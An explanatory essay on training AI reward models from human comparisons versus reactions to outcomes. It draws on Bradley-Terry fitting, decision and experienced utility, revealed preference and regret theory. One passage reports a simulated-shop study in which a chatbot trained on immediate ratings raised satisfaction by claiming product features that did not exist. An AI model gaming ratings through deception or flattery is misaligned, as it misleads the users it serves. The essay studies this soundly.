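# Learning human values from regret and reactions to outcomes

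## Choices, reactions and reward models

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their answers. Most often, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one before anybody has acted on either. People also judge decisions afterwards, as when they regret a purchase, move back home, or find that a decision they dreaded has turned out well. An outcome reaction is a feeling, rating or action that follows once a person knows the outcome, and it is also evidence of what that person values. Economists and psychologists have long argued over how such reactions relate to evidence from people's choices, and machine-learning researchers have begun to train AI systems on judgements of outcomes.

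Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper in Leeds, asks an assistant whether to take a job in Bristol. The assistant makes a warm, well-organised case for going. Ruth gives the answer a thumbs-up and moves. Six months later, she might wish she had stayed, because she has a long commute, few friends and a manager she can't stand. Or she might be glad she went, because the job is better than any she had in Leeds. Either way, she has provided three pieces of evidence. The thumbs-up is an immediate rating, given at the end of the conversation and before its consequences. The move is a choice, and her verdict at six months is an outcome reaction.

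Ruth's rating of the advice, her choice and her later feelings about the outcome need not agree. She might have given a thumbs-down to an answer that pressed her about rents and her small savings, moved anyway, and run out of money by spring. Or she might have loved the case for going but stayed because her sister was ill. She may also judge the move differently from the advice. If she regrets going because the firm lost its biggest client in her fourth month, she may still think the assistant advised her well, given what either of them could have known. If a developer then asked her to rate the old conversation again, she would be giving a hindsight rating, which could differ from both her original thumbs-up and her feelings about Bristol.

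### How comparisons become a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the assistant against it. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers people judge better. The judgements are usually pairwise comparisons. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes labellers marking their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then commonly reduce to A or B. Developers use judgements partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

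To get from a pile of As and Bs to a score, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden score r, and makes the probability that a labeller prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A makes a warm case for moving to Bristol, and answer B is drier and lists what Ruth should find out first. If the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that about 73 in 100 labellers will pick A. A gap of 0 would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

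Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73 and the labeller picks A, the penalty is 0.31, and the adjustment pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment pushes the scores towards each other nearly three times as hard. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers no labeller has read. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, describes a typical case. The developers added a layer that outputs a single number to an existing language model with 72 billion parameters, then fitted the model to human comparisons in one pass through the data. They treat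 the number as a proxy for the quality of a response.

The scores this procedure produces have no fixed zero. Adding ten to both r(A) and r(B) leaves the predicted probability at 0.73, so nobody can tell from comparisons alone whether the labellers thought both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. Lambert makes the same point about the raw data, noting that the preferred answer is often merely the less bad of the two.

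The model also uses one score for all labellers. A gap of 1 fits equally well whether each labeller leans mildly towards the warm answer or 73 per cent always want encouragement and 27 per cent never do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains in terms of voting that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on who did the labelling and how the fitting procedure combines their choices.

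Once the developers have the reward model, they let the assistant write answers, score each one, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the usual form of this step, which includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model the developers started with. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what labellers compared. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons directly, but the evidence is the same.)

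No one follows the assistant's advice to see how it turns out before the labellers rate it. If labellers tend to prefer encouragement, the assistant learns to encourage people, whether they go on to thrive or end up broke. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that labellers work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simulated shop. As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction at the end of the chat rose steadily while the real value of what customers bought fell below zero, partly because the chatbot had started to claim features the products lacked. Another language model played the customers and the raters, so the experiment shows that training on immediate ratings can have this effect, but not how often it does with real people.

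### Human comparisons in current training

Less of this rests on human judgement than it used to. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists three main ways to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. No program can verify whether Ruth should move, so training a model to give that kind of advice has to rely on the first two methods.

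Language models now do much of the comparing in preference training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a set of principles, show a model two answers and some of the principles, and ask which answer fits the principles better. The model's choices replace the labellers'. Much of the reason for the shift is cost. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. Developers also have models write rubrics, which are checklists specific to one request, and score answers against them.

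Developers still use human comparisons. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a serious competitive advantage, and that the more careful studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to machines. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, that human feedback "continues to play a central role" beside synthetic data that developers generate from written principles. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 fits that description. It says that the later stages of training aim for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's written constitution, and it mentions paid workers who help to improve the models through "preference selection". According to leaked documents that Cox (2026) describes in *Inside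 ‘Project Lily’*, people read users' ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. The exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest systems is not public.

The balance matters less for Ruth's problem, because using a language model to compare answers changes who judges them but not when. A model comparing two answers about Bristol against a list of principles has no more information about how the move will go than a hurried labeller does. Good principles may well help, since "do not overstate the case" would count against the warm answer. But somebody had to decide that this principle serves people like Ruth, and her experience is part of the evidence on whether it does.

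### Decision utility and experienced utility

Comparisons measure what economists call decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choice. An observer infers it from what the person chooses. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes it from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels to the person living through it. Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in roughly this second sense in the eighteenth century.

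In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other shocks him each time he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally likely to use either toaster. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but different experienced utility. An observer who recorded only his choices would conclude that he doesn't mind shocks.

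By the time Kahneman and colleagues wrote, most economists had set experienced utility aside. They thought nobody could measure a private feeling, or needed to, because rational people who care about how they feel will already choose accordingly. (Economists call a preference that they infer from someone's choices a revealed preference.) Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. They point out that loudness and warmth are private too, yet people's reports of them follow the physical stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person, and so do reports of pleasure and pain. As for the second reason, the toaster owner is an extreme case, but they find that people with good memories also make choices that leave them feeling worse than they needed to.

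A reward model estimates decision utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that the fitting procedure is the same one economists use to estimate utility from choices between, say, bus and car. Here the choices are between pieces of text. The estimate is rather remote from Ruth's decision, because it concerns the labellers' choice between two answers, while she chose between two cities. Her move shows her decision utility for Bristol, but her experienced utility begins only on her first evening in the new flat.

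Experienced utility comes in more than one form. Kahneman and colleagues call the feeling of the moment instant utility, and a person's later evaluation of the whole episode remembered utility. Ruth's belief, when she was in Leeds, about how Bristol would feel is predicted utility, which psychologists call an affective forecast. Her verdict at six months draws on both memory and her present mood, so it does not directly measure how the six months felt.

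Reports of experience have a natural zero, which comparisons lack. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pleasure and pain, like heat and cold, meet at a recognisable neutral point that is "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". Ruth can therefore report that Bristol is bad, whereas a labeller who prefers answer A to answer B hasn't reported whether either answer is good or bad.

### Three meanings of regret

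Regret is narrower than feeling bad because it involves comparing the outcome with what another choice would have brought. The word has three uses in the literature, which are easy to confuse.

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if an option turns out badly. Ruth, still in Leeds, pictures herself at fifty wondering what would have happened in Bristol, and accepts the job there partly to avoid that regret. She has only imagined the regret, but it has affected her choice, so her decision utility already includes it.

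Experienced regret is what she feels in month six when she compares her life in Bristol with the one she believes she would have had in Leeds. She can only imagine the life in Leeds, and she may imagine it as better than it would have been.

In machine learning, algorithmic regret is a measure of how far an action or policy falls short of the best one available, not an emotion. If a news site shows 1,000 readers a headline that 5 per cent of them click, when it could have shown one that 8 per cent would click, the regret is 30 clicks.

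People can feel regret even when the policy they followed has zero algorithmic regret. Suppose seven in ten people in Ruth's position end up better off for moving and three in ten end up worse off, by similar amounts. Moving is then the best policy on the information available, and its algorithmic regret, averaged over everyone who faces the choice, is zero. Three in ten will still wish they had stayed. A developer who treated each of those regrets as proof of bad advice would be committing outcome bias, which is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. All ten verdicts together would be better evidence of whether the advice was good, although people who choose to move probably differ from people who don't, which is one reason to study outcomes that people receive at random.

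### Feelings and values

A reward model could learn people's values from pairwise comparisons or from reactions to outcomes. Pairwise comparisons are quick to collect, and the person making them can consider both options, but only from descriptions. Reactions come from someone who has experienced the outcome, but they arrive late, are affected by luck and mood, and usually concern only one of the options. The question is when a reward model trained on reactions would capture people's values better than one trained on comparisons, and when it would do worse.

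The answer depends partly on what "values" means, and we shouldn't assume it means feelings. Kahneman and colleagues decline to endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are our "sovereign masters", and they confine their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already established experienced utility as a relevant standard. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the principles that shape how a person judges many different situations, which they treat as deeper than passing preferences.

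Suppose Ruth moved from Leeds to Bristol to look after her father in his last year. She might have been tired and lonely for most of it and rated nearly every week as bad, yet never wished she had stayed. A reward model trained on her weekly ratings would score advice to move as a mistake, but one trained on her regret would not.

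## What a choice reveals about values

Ruth gave up a job and a flat to be with her father in Bristol for the last year of his life, which is fairly strong evidence that being there mattered to her. Someone who saw only her weekly ratings of Bristol would have been puzzled by the move. Economists have built a whole theory on evidence from choices like hers.

### From purchases to a utility function

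Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study consumers without making claims about pleasure, by assuming only a consistency condition now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they should never buy the second basket when they can afford the first.

Suppose Ruth spends her leisure money on cinema tickets and restaurant meals. In January a ticket costs £10 and a meal £20, and she spends £60 on two of each. She could have bought four tickets and one meal for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for two of each. In February meals fall to £10, and she spends £50 on four tickets and one meal, although two of each would have cost only £40. Her purchases now break the condition, and if she likes having more of both goods, no fixed ranking could have produced them. If February tickets had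 instead cost £5 and meals £25, she could have bought four tickets and one meal for £45 without breaking the condition, because two of each would have cost £60.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed what economists can conclude from a whole record of purchases. Give each month's basket a utility u, and each month a positive number λ for the worth of an extra pound. Then look for values that satisfy this inequality for every pair of months i and j:

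u(j) ≤ u(i) + λ(i) × (cost of basket j in month i − cost of basket i in month i)

For Ruth, the January prices require u(Feb) ≤ u(Jan), since both baskets cost £60. The February prices require u(Jan) ≤ u(Feb) − 10λ(Feb), since the January basket would have been £10 cheaper. No numbers satisfy both. Afriat proved that a solution exists exactly when the purchases contain no such cycle of any length. An economist can use the solution to construct a utility function that every purchase in the record maximises.

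The theorem lets economists treat a consistent shopper as if she were maximising a function. She need not have that function in mind, and many different functions will fit the same record of choices. Reward modelling doesn't require consistent choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats them as partly random. If a labeller picks answer A on Monday and answer B on Tuesday, the fitting procedure treats the change as noise around a fixed gap in scores, even if the labeller had a reason for it.

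### Beliefs, norms and the menu

To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to know what the chooser thought the options were. If Ruth took the Bristol job believing the commute was twenty minutes, and it is an hour and ten, she chose a job that doesn't exist. She may also have missed an advert for a better one in Sheffield, in which case her choice is no evidence that she ranks Bristol above it. Pairwise comparisons have an advantage here, because the developer knows exactly which two answers the labeller saw. The developer doesn't know what the labeller believed about them. A labeller who prefers an answer because of a false claim in it may have wanted an accurate answer all along. (A later section covers the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it.)

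Amartya Sen objected that even a well-informed choice need not show what is best for the chooser. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you act against that suffering because you think it is wrong, whether or not doing so would make you feel better. Choices made from commitment can leave people worse off in their own judgment, so they may be excellent evidence of a person's values but poor evidence of their welfare.

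Sen also argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that a sensible person's choice between two options can depend on what other options are available. A polite guest takes nothing if there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the usual consistency conditions. The choice is still sensible, because the guest likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one.

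The act of choosing can also affect what people choose. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would be happiest if someone else decided to give her all of a sum of money. If she has to divide it herself, she feels responsible and splits it equally. Asking her whether she would rather have the other person decide doesn't reveal what would make her happiest, because she would feel responsible for that choice too. A planner who went by her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split is best for her.

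*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) answers a related criticism, that economists cannot infer preferences from behaviour without tacitly assuming mental states such as beliefs. Thoma concedes that economists need some account of how the person sees the options, but argues that preference can still be a pattern in behaviour. On this view, the polite guest chooses between "take the last apple" and "take nothing" in one case, and between "take an apple and leave one" and "take nothing" in the other. The options differ, so the choices don't conflict. The difficulty is deciding when economists may redescribe options in this way, because if they could do so whenever two choices clash, no behaviour would count as inconsistent.

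Some philosophers object that a preference which is only a pattern in choices can't explain those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many choices under one pattern, without naming a cause. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that the recent defences of the theory all fail. A good summary of behaviour may be enough for training an AI system to predict which answer people will pick. It is less helpful for training one to serve their values, because Norma's equal split looks the same as an equal split by someone who loves equality.

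### When a person's choices conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a way to judge what is better for people whose choices are inconsistent. They count option x as better than y if the person never, under any circumstances, chooses y when x is available. Suppose someone picks fruit over crisps at noon and crisps over fruit at midnight, but never picks crackers when either is available. Fruit and crisps both rank above crackers, but the method doesn't rank fruit against crisps.

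This avoids guessing at a hidden preference, but it gives no answer where people's choices are least consistent, which is often where they most need help. To resolve some of these cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the midnight snacker couldn't read the packets, the economist could discard the midnight choice and rely on the one made at noon.

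Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object to a more ambitious project, which they call preference purification. Many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover what the inner agent wants by stripping out the errors. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think the inner agent exists. They imagine someone with perfect memory, attention and self-control, but ordinary human feelings, choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. If this person feels more drawn to whichever is at the front of the counter, better reasoning won't reveal which one they "truly" prefer, because it isn't a logical error for feelings to depend on the display.

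One approach is to show people their inconsistencies and let them decide. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw simple diagrams of six rules of rational choice. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A when C is gone. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice determined by the rule or to make it themselves, knowing that their payment might depend on the decision. About 85 per cent opted for the rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the experimenters also offered a reversed version of each rule, and only about 10 per cent accepted those.

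The participants then chose among lotteries that tend to produce violations of the rules. For example, someone might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 from a set of three lotteries, but switch to a 40 per cent chance of $6 when the worst lottery is removed. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30 per cent of the time against 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance). The experimenters then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47 per cent of cases, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. In 13 per cent they dropped the rule and kept their choices, and in 37 per cent they left the conflict unresolved.

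This looks like good evidence that many inconsistent choices are mistakes by the chooser's own standards, but it may hold for only some of the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time, comparing how often people revised their choices to fit each rule with how often they revised them to fit its reversed version. They found a clear difference for only two of the six rules, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). In their own experiment with 451 new participants, they tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives and again found a difference, though the effects were smaller.

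Bayle and colleagues suspect that people miss violations of the more complicated rules, several of which involve mixtures of lotteries. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the other rules requires only that people choose the same way twice. But just 5 per cent of the original participants had accepted the reverse of that rule, so there was very little to compare it with.

The two rules that held up are the ones a reward model most depends on, since giving each answer a single score implies both. So it would be reasonable to show labellers their inconsistent comparisons and ask them to reconsider. Infante and colleagues could still reply that the revised choices show a wish to be consistent, and Nielsen and Rehbeck allow for that possibility. The results also may not extend to choices that involve manners or relationships, since small lotteries involve neither. The polite guest,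 for example, would presumably not revise either choice after being shown the two bowls of apples.

### Choices and expected happiness

If people always chose whatever they expected to make them happiest, records of their choices and of their expected happiness would contain the same information. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether they do with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. Each person read hypothetical choices between two options. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six. Most people said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with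 life. As a check, some people answered only one of these questions.

People's choices matched what they expected would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches were in the same direction. Among the students, 23 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, and 1 per cent said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that involved money, it affected people's choices more than it affected their predictions of happiness. The gap was widest in a choice between following a passion and taking a more practical career, where 35 per cent of students expected to be happier following the passion but would choose the practical career. The average gap was about a third smaller when different people answered the questions about choice and happiness, so asking the same person both probably exaggerates it.

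Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how the options compared on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but after accounting for happiness, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped explain what people chose. These other aspects mattered little in a choice between an apple and an orange, but much more in some decisions the students had named as important in their own lives.

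These choices could reflect values or errors. Some psychologists think people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and neglect how they will feel. But only 7 per cent of the students said that any choice they had made against their expected happiness was a mistake, and 23 per cent thought they would regret one. If those forecasts of regret are right, a reward model trained on happiness would mark down many choices that one trained on regret would not.

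These jobs were imaginary, but a second study by Benjamin and the same colleagues, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), used a real decision. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a central system assigns places in a way that gives students almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after the deadline for submitting rankings, before anyone knew the results. For each of their top four programmes, students predicted their happiness and life satisfaction, and placed the life they would have there on a ladder from worst possible to best possible. They also rated each programme from 1 to 100 on nine features, such as prestige and location.

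The economists then estimated how much each feature counted in the students' rankings and in their predictions, using an extension of the kind of formula that turns comparisons into a reward model. For two programmes that differ by 20 points on one feature and are otherwise alike, the table uses these estimates to give the chance that the better one comes out ahead.

| Feature that is 20 points better | Student's actual ranking | Expected happiness during training | Expected place on the ladder |
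|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 54% |
| Desirability for partner | 63% | 52% | 55% |
| Future career prospects | 65% | 54% | 65% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 65% |

Prestige clearly affected where students wanted to go but not how happy they expected to be there. They also gave their partners' wishes far more weight in the ranking than in any forecast of their own well-being. To test whether students were giving up happiness now for happiness later, the economists also asked about the first ten years of their careers, the remaining years of work, and retirement. Prestige had very little weight even in the combination of these answers that best predicted choice.

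The two studies are the main evidence that choices reveal values that reports of happiness don't capture. However, only about 18 per cent of the medical students who received the survey completed it. Both studies also measured expected happiness, and people make errors in forecasting their feelings. But those errors can't explain why the students' choices differed from their forecasts, because the students made both with the same beliefs.

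The second study also suggests that testing a reward model by how often it predicts people's choices can miss errors in how it weighs their values. When a student put two programmes on different rungs of the ladder, the student actually preferred the higher one 80 per cent of the time, even though the ladder gave prestige and partners much too little weight. This can happen because in many pairs one programme is better on almost everything, so nearly any weighting will pick it. A reward model could likewise predict most comparisons correctly and still weigh encouragement against accuracy quite differently from the people who made them. The error would show up once the assistant had learned to give up one for the other.

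### Clicks and considered choices

The medical students had months to think about their rankings, but much of the behaviour that technology companies record takes less than a second. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ask what a platform that wanted to benefit its users would learn from such behaviour.

In one model of app use, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, weighing what it expects to get from a session against other uses of the time. Once the session starts, the impulsive side may keep scrolling even when the next item isn't worth the time. In a simplified version, only impulse keeps the user scrolling, and each item has a 50 per cent chance of leading to another, so the average session is two items long. If the platform finds more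 tempting material and the chance rises to 90 per cent, the average becomes ten. Engagement has then grown fivefold, even though the user may value none of the extra eight items.

In the full model, a platform can raise engagement steadily until the user's reflective side decides the app is no longer worth opening, and the user quits. But people also stay longer when the items become more worthwhile, and then their time is better spent. The platform can't tell from session length alone which has happened.

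A click and a considered comparison are different kinds of evidence, though developers may call both "preferences". A click is a real act that takes a little time or effort, but it may come from impulse. A labeller's comparison is more deliberate, but the labeller usually has nothing at stake. Even a person's own stated choice can differ from what they would endorse. In the 2012 study by Benjamin and colleagues, what people said they would want themselves to choose differed from what they thought they would choose in 28 per cent of cases.

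### Preferences in AI alignment

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the field relies too heavily on the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems are safe if developers align them with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79 per cent of the papers never defined values and 82 per cent used preferences in their place, a habit they trace to revealed preference theory. The second figure is less surprising because they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, which made a focus on preferences likely. The study's readers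 agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper had defined values.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who ranks career above relationships may be acting from ambition or from social pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. A ranking also leaves out reasons. Someone may care about their health in order to be there for their children, and a developer who knew that reason would have a better idea of how to advise them in a situation nobody had asked about.

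Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by correcting for bias or excluding choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues rightly reply that each repair needs a judgement from outside the theory about which choices to trust. Bernheim and Rangel, for example, need one when they discard choices. But Edelman and colleagues need such judgements too, because they want AI systems to work with structured descriptions of values that separate love and responsibility from fads and addictions, and somebody has to decide what belongs in each group. They acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

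Some developers have defended preference training by limiting what they claim it does. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, said that the method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help Ruth much when she asks whether to move.

The happiness studies support a stronger reply. Preferences do mix values with impulse and pressure, but they also reflect purpose, family and a partner's wishes. A developer who replaced them with happiness ratings would lose some of what people care about most. Reactions are also subject to pressure. Ruth might regret moving to Bristol mainly because her mother rings every Sunday to say she should never have left Leeds, and a reward model trained on that regret would partly learn her mother's opinion.

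## How anticipated regret affects choices

Ruth could have stayed in Leeds because she expected her mother's Sunday calls to make her regret leaving. Regret she never felt would then have determined her choice. A reward model fitted to choices like that partly reflects what people want and partly what they fear regretting. Decision theorists have worked out in some detail how that fear can change a choice.

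### Minimax regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced an early rule based on anticipated regret, for people who can list the possible futures but can't say how likely each one is. An option's regret in a given future is the best payoff any option would give in that future, minus the option's own payoff. The rule, called minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret across those futures is smallest.

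Suppose Ruth is choosing between the job in Bristol and her current one in Leeds, and has no idea whether a recession is coming. She rates each possible result out of ten. Then a friend suggests starting her own insolvency practice, which would do well only in a recession.

| Option | Growth | Recession | Largest regret, two jobs only | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol job | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
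| Leeds job | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Insolvency work | 0 | 9 | – | 10 |

Before the friend speaks, Ruth's largest possible regret is 3 points if she chooses Bristol, which happens if there is a recession and she could have been in Leeds. It is 5 if she chooses Leeds, so the rule picks Bristol. The insolvency work would be worth 9 in a recession, which raises the largest regret for Bristol to 7 and leaves Leeds at 5, so the rule now picks Leeds. Ruth was never going to take the insolvency work, but having it available reversed her ranking of the two jobs.

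This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage's regret is also only arithmetic, so a computer could follow the rule as well as Ruth could.

### Regret theory

Two papers published in 1982 added regret to mathematical models of choice, one by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the other, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by David Bell. Bell started from evidence that people often don't maximise the expected utility of their money. To do that, they would multiply the utility of each possible payoff by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Bell suggested that money alone may not fully describe an outcome, because someone who learns that another choice would have paid more also feels a loss, and may give up some money to avoid that feeling.

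In regret theory, a person compares two options one state of the world at a time, and prefers A to B when

Σ p(s) × Q(u(A,s) − u(B,s)) > 0

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(A,s) is the utility of A's outcome in that state, leaving regret aside. The function Q converts the gap between the two options into regret, or into what Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. Q is antisymmetric (Q(−d) = −Q(d)), so the regret of getting 10 when you could have had 20 is as strong as the rejoicing of getting 20 when you could have had 10. Q is also convex for gains (it curves upwards), so one gap of 20 counts for more than two gaps of 10. If Q were a straight line, the theory would reduce to expected utility.

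The curve lets the theory explain a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many of them would also take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. These choices together violate expected utility theory, because the second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million added to both options. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, point out that anyone who takes the gamble in the second pair and wins nothing will be devastated, having turned down a sure million. In the first pair, neither option guarantees a prize. If the two lotteries are drawn separately, someone who takes the 11 per cent chance may win nothing and then learn that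 the other ticket won $5 million, the largest possible gap between the two outcomes.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose three states are equally likely, and three options pay these amounts in pounds.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Let utility equal the payoff, and let Q(d) be d squared with the sign of d kept. Comparing A with B gives gaps of −10, −10 and +20. Applying Q gives −100, −100 and +400, which average +67, so the person prefers A. Comparing B with C gives gaps of −10, +20 and −10, and comparing C with A gives +20, −10 and −10. These are the same three numbers in a different order, so the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

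In each comparison the person accepts two small regrets to avoid a large one, and will even pay to do so. If every payoff of A falls by £1, to 9, 19 and 29, the gaps with B become −11, −11 and +19. Q then gives −121, −121 and +361, and the average is still positive, at about 40. The person therefore picks A, although B's payoffs are 10, 20 and 30 and each option's payoffs are equally likely. Without knowing which payoffs go together, anyone who prefers more money to less would have picked B.

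A dealer could exploit this. Someone who holds B will pay £1 to swap it for A, another £1 to swap A for C, and another £1 to get B back, ending up with the original option and £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The standard reply is that people who can see all three options needn't treat them as a series of pairs. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, starts from assumptions close to those Savage used to derive expected utility, but drops transitivity. He then covers larger sets by letting the preference between two options depend on the rest of the set. That would let someone treat A, B and C as equally good when all three are available, and decline to pay for any swap. The drawback is the menu-dependence that Ruth ran into with the insolvency work.

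### A reward model fitted to the cycle

Suppose a hundred labellers compare these options, and every one of them picks A over B, B over C and C over A. A Bradley–Terry model must fit these choices with one score per option. If the scores are equal, the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is 0.69 per choice, or 2.08 for the whole cycle. Raising A's score by 1 cuts the penalty for "A over B" to 0.31 but raises the penalty for "C over A" to 1.31, so the total rises to 2.32. The score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, and a gap in the wrong direction raises the penalty more than an equal gap in the right direction lowers it. Unequal scores therefore always fit worse, so the model gives A, B and C the same score.

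The fitted model then predicts that labellers will split evenly on every pair, although they were unanimous on each one. It would give the options the same scores if labellers had chosen by tossing a coin.

Equal scores are reasonable for the original three options, since each gives the same chance of 10, 20 or 30. They are less reasonable once A pays a pound less, but the three choices don't change, so the model still scores A and B equally. If the developer had collected only comparisons of A with B, the model would score A higher, and a system trained on that score would learn to give up money to avoid large regrets.

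Labellers who compare two answers about Bristol don't see a table of states and won't experience the result themselves, so anticipated regret can affect their comparisons only if they imagine how someone like Ruth would feel after following each answer. It probably has more effect on the decisions people make for themselves, and therefore on any training signal that developers take from what users do afterward.

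### When regret and transitivity conflict

Some cycle follows whenever Q isn't a straight line, not just with these numbers. Suppose the person's preferences are transitive. A, B and C offer the same chances of the same payoffs, so with some mild assumptions the person must be indifferent between them. Indifference between A and B means the three terms cancel, so Q(20) = Q(10) + Q(10). The same argument works with any three payoffs, so applying Q to the sum of two gaps must give the same result as applying Q to each gap and adding. Only a straight line does that, and with a straight line the theory is expected utility.

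Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that this doesn't depend on adding regrets up. They allowed a person to evaluate the whole collection of possible regrets in almost any way, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst one, and found that the preferences still had to be either intransitive or consistent with expected utility. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a gap in the first step of the published proof. That step didn't assume that the person can rank every pair of options, and someone who ranks nothing has no cycles in their preferences but isn't indifferent either. Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, agreed and restated the step with that assumption, continuity, and a condition that more money is better, which leaves the main result intact.

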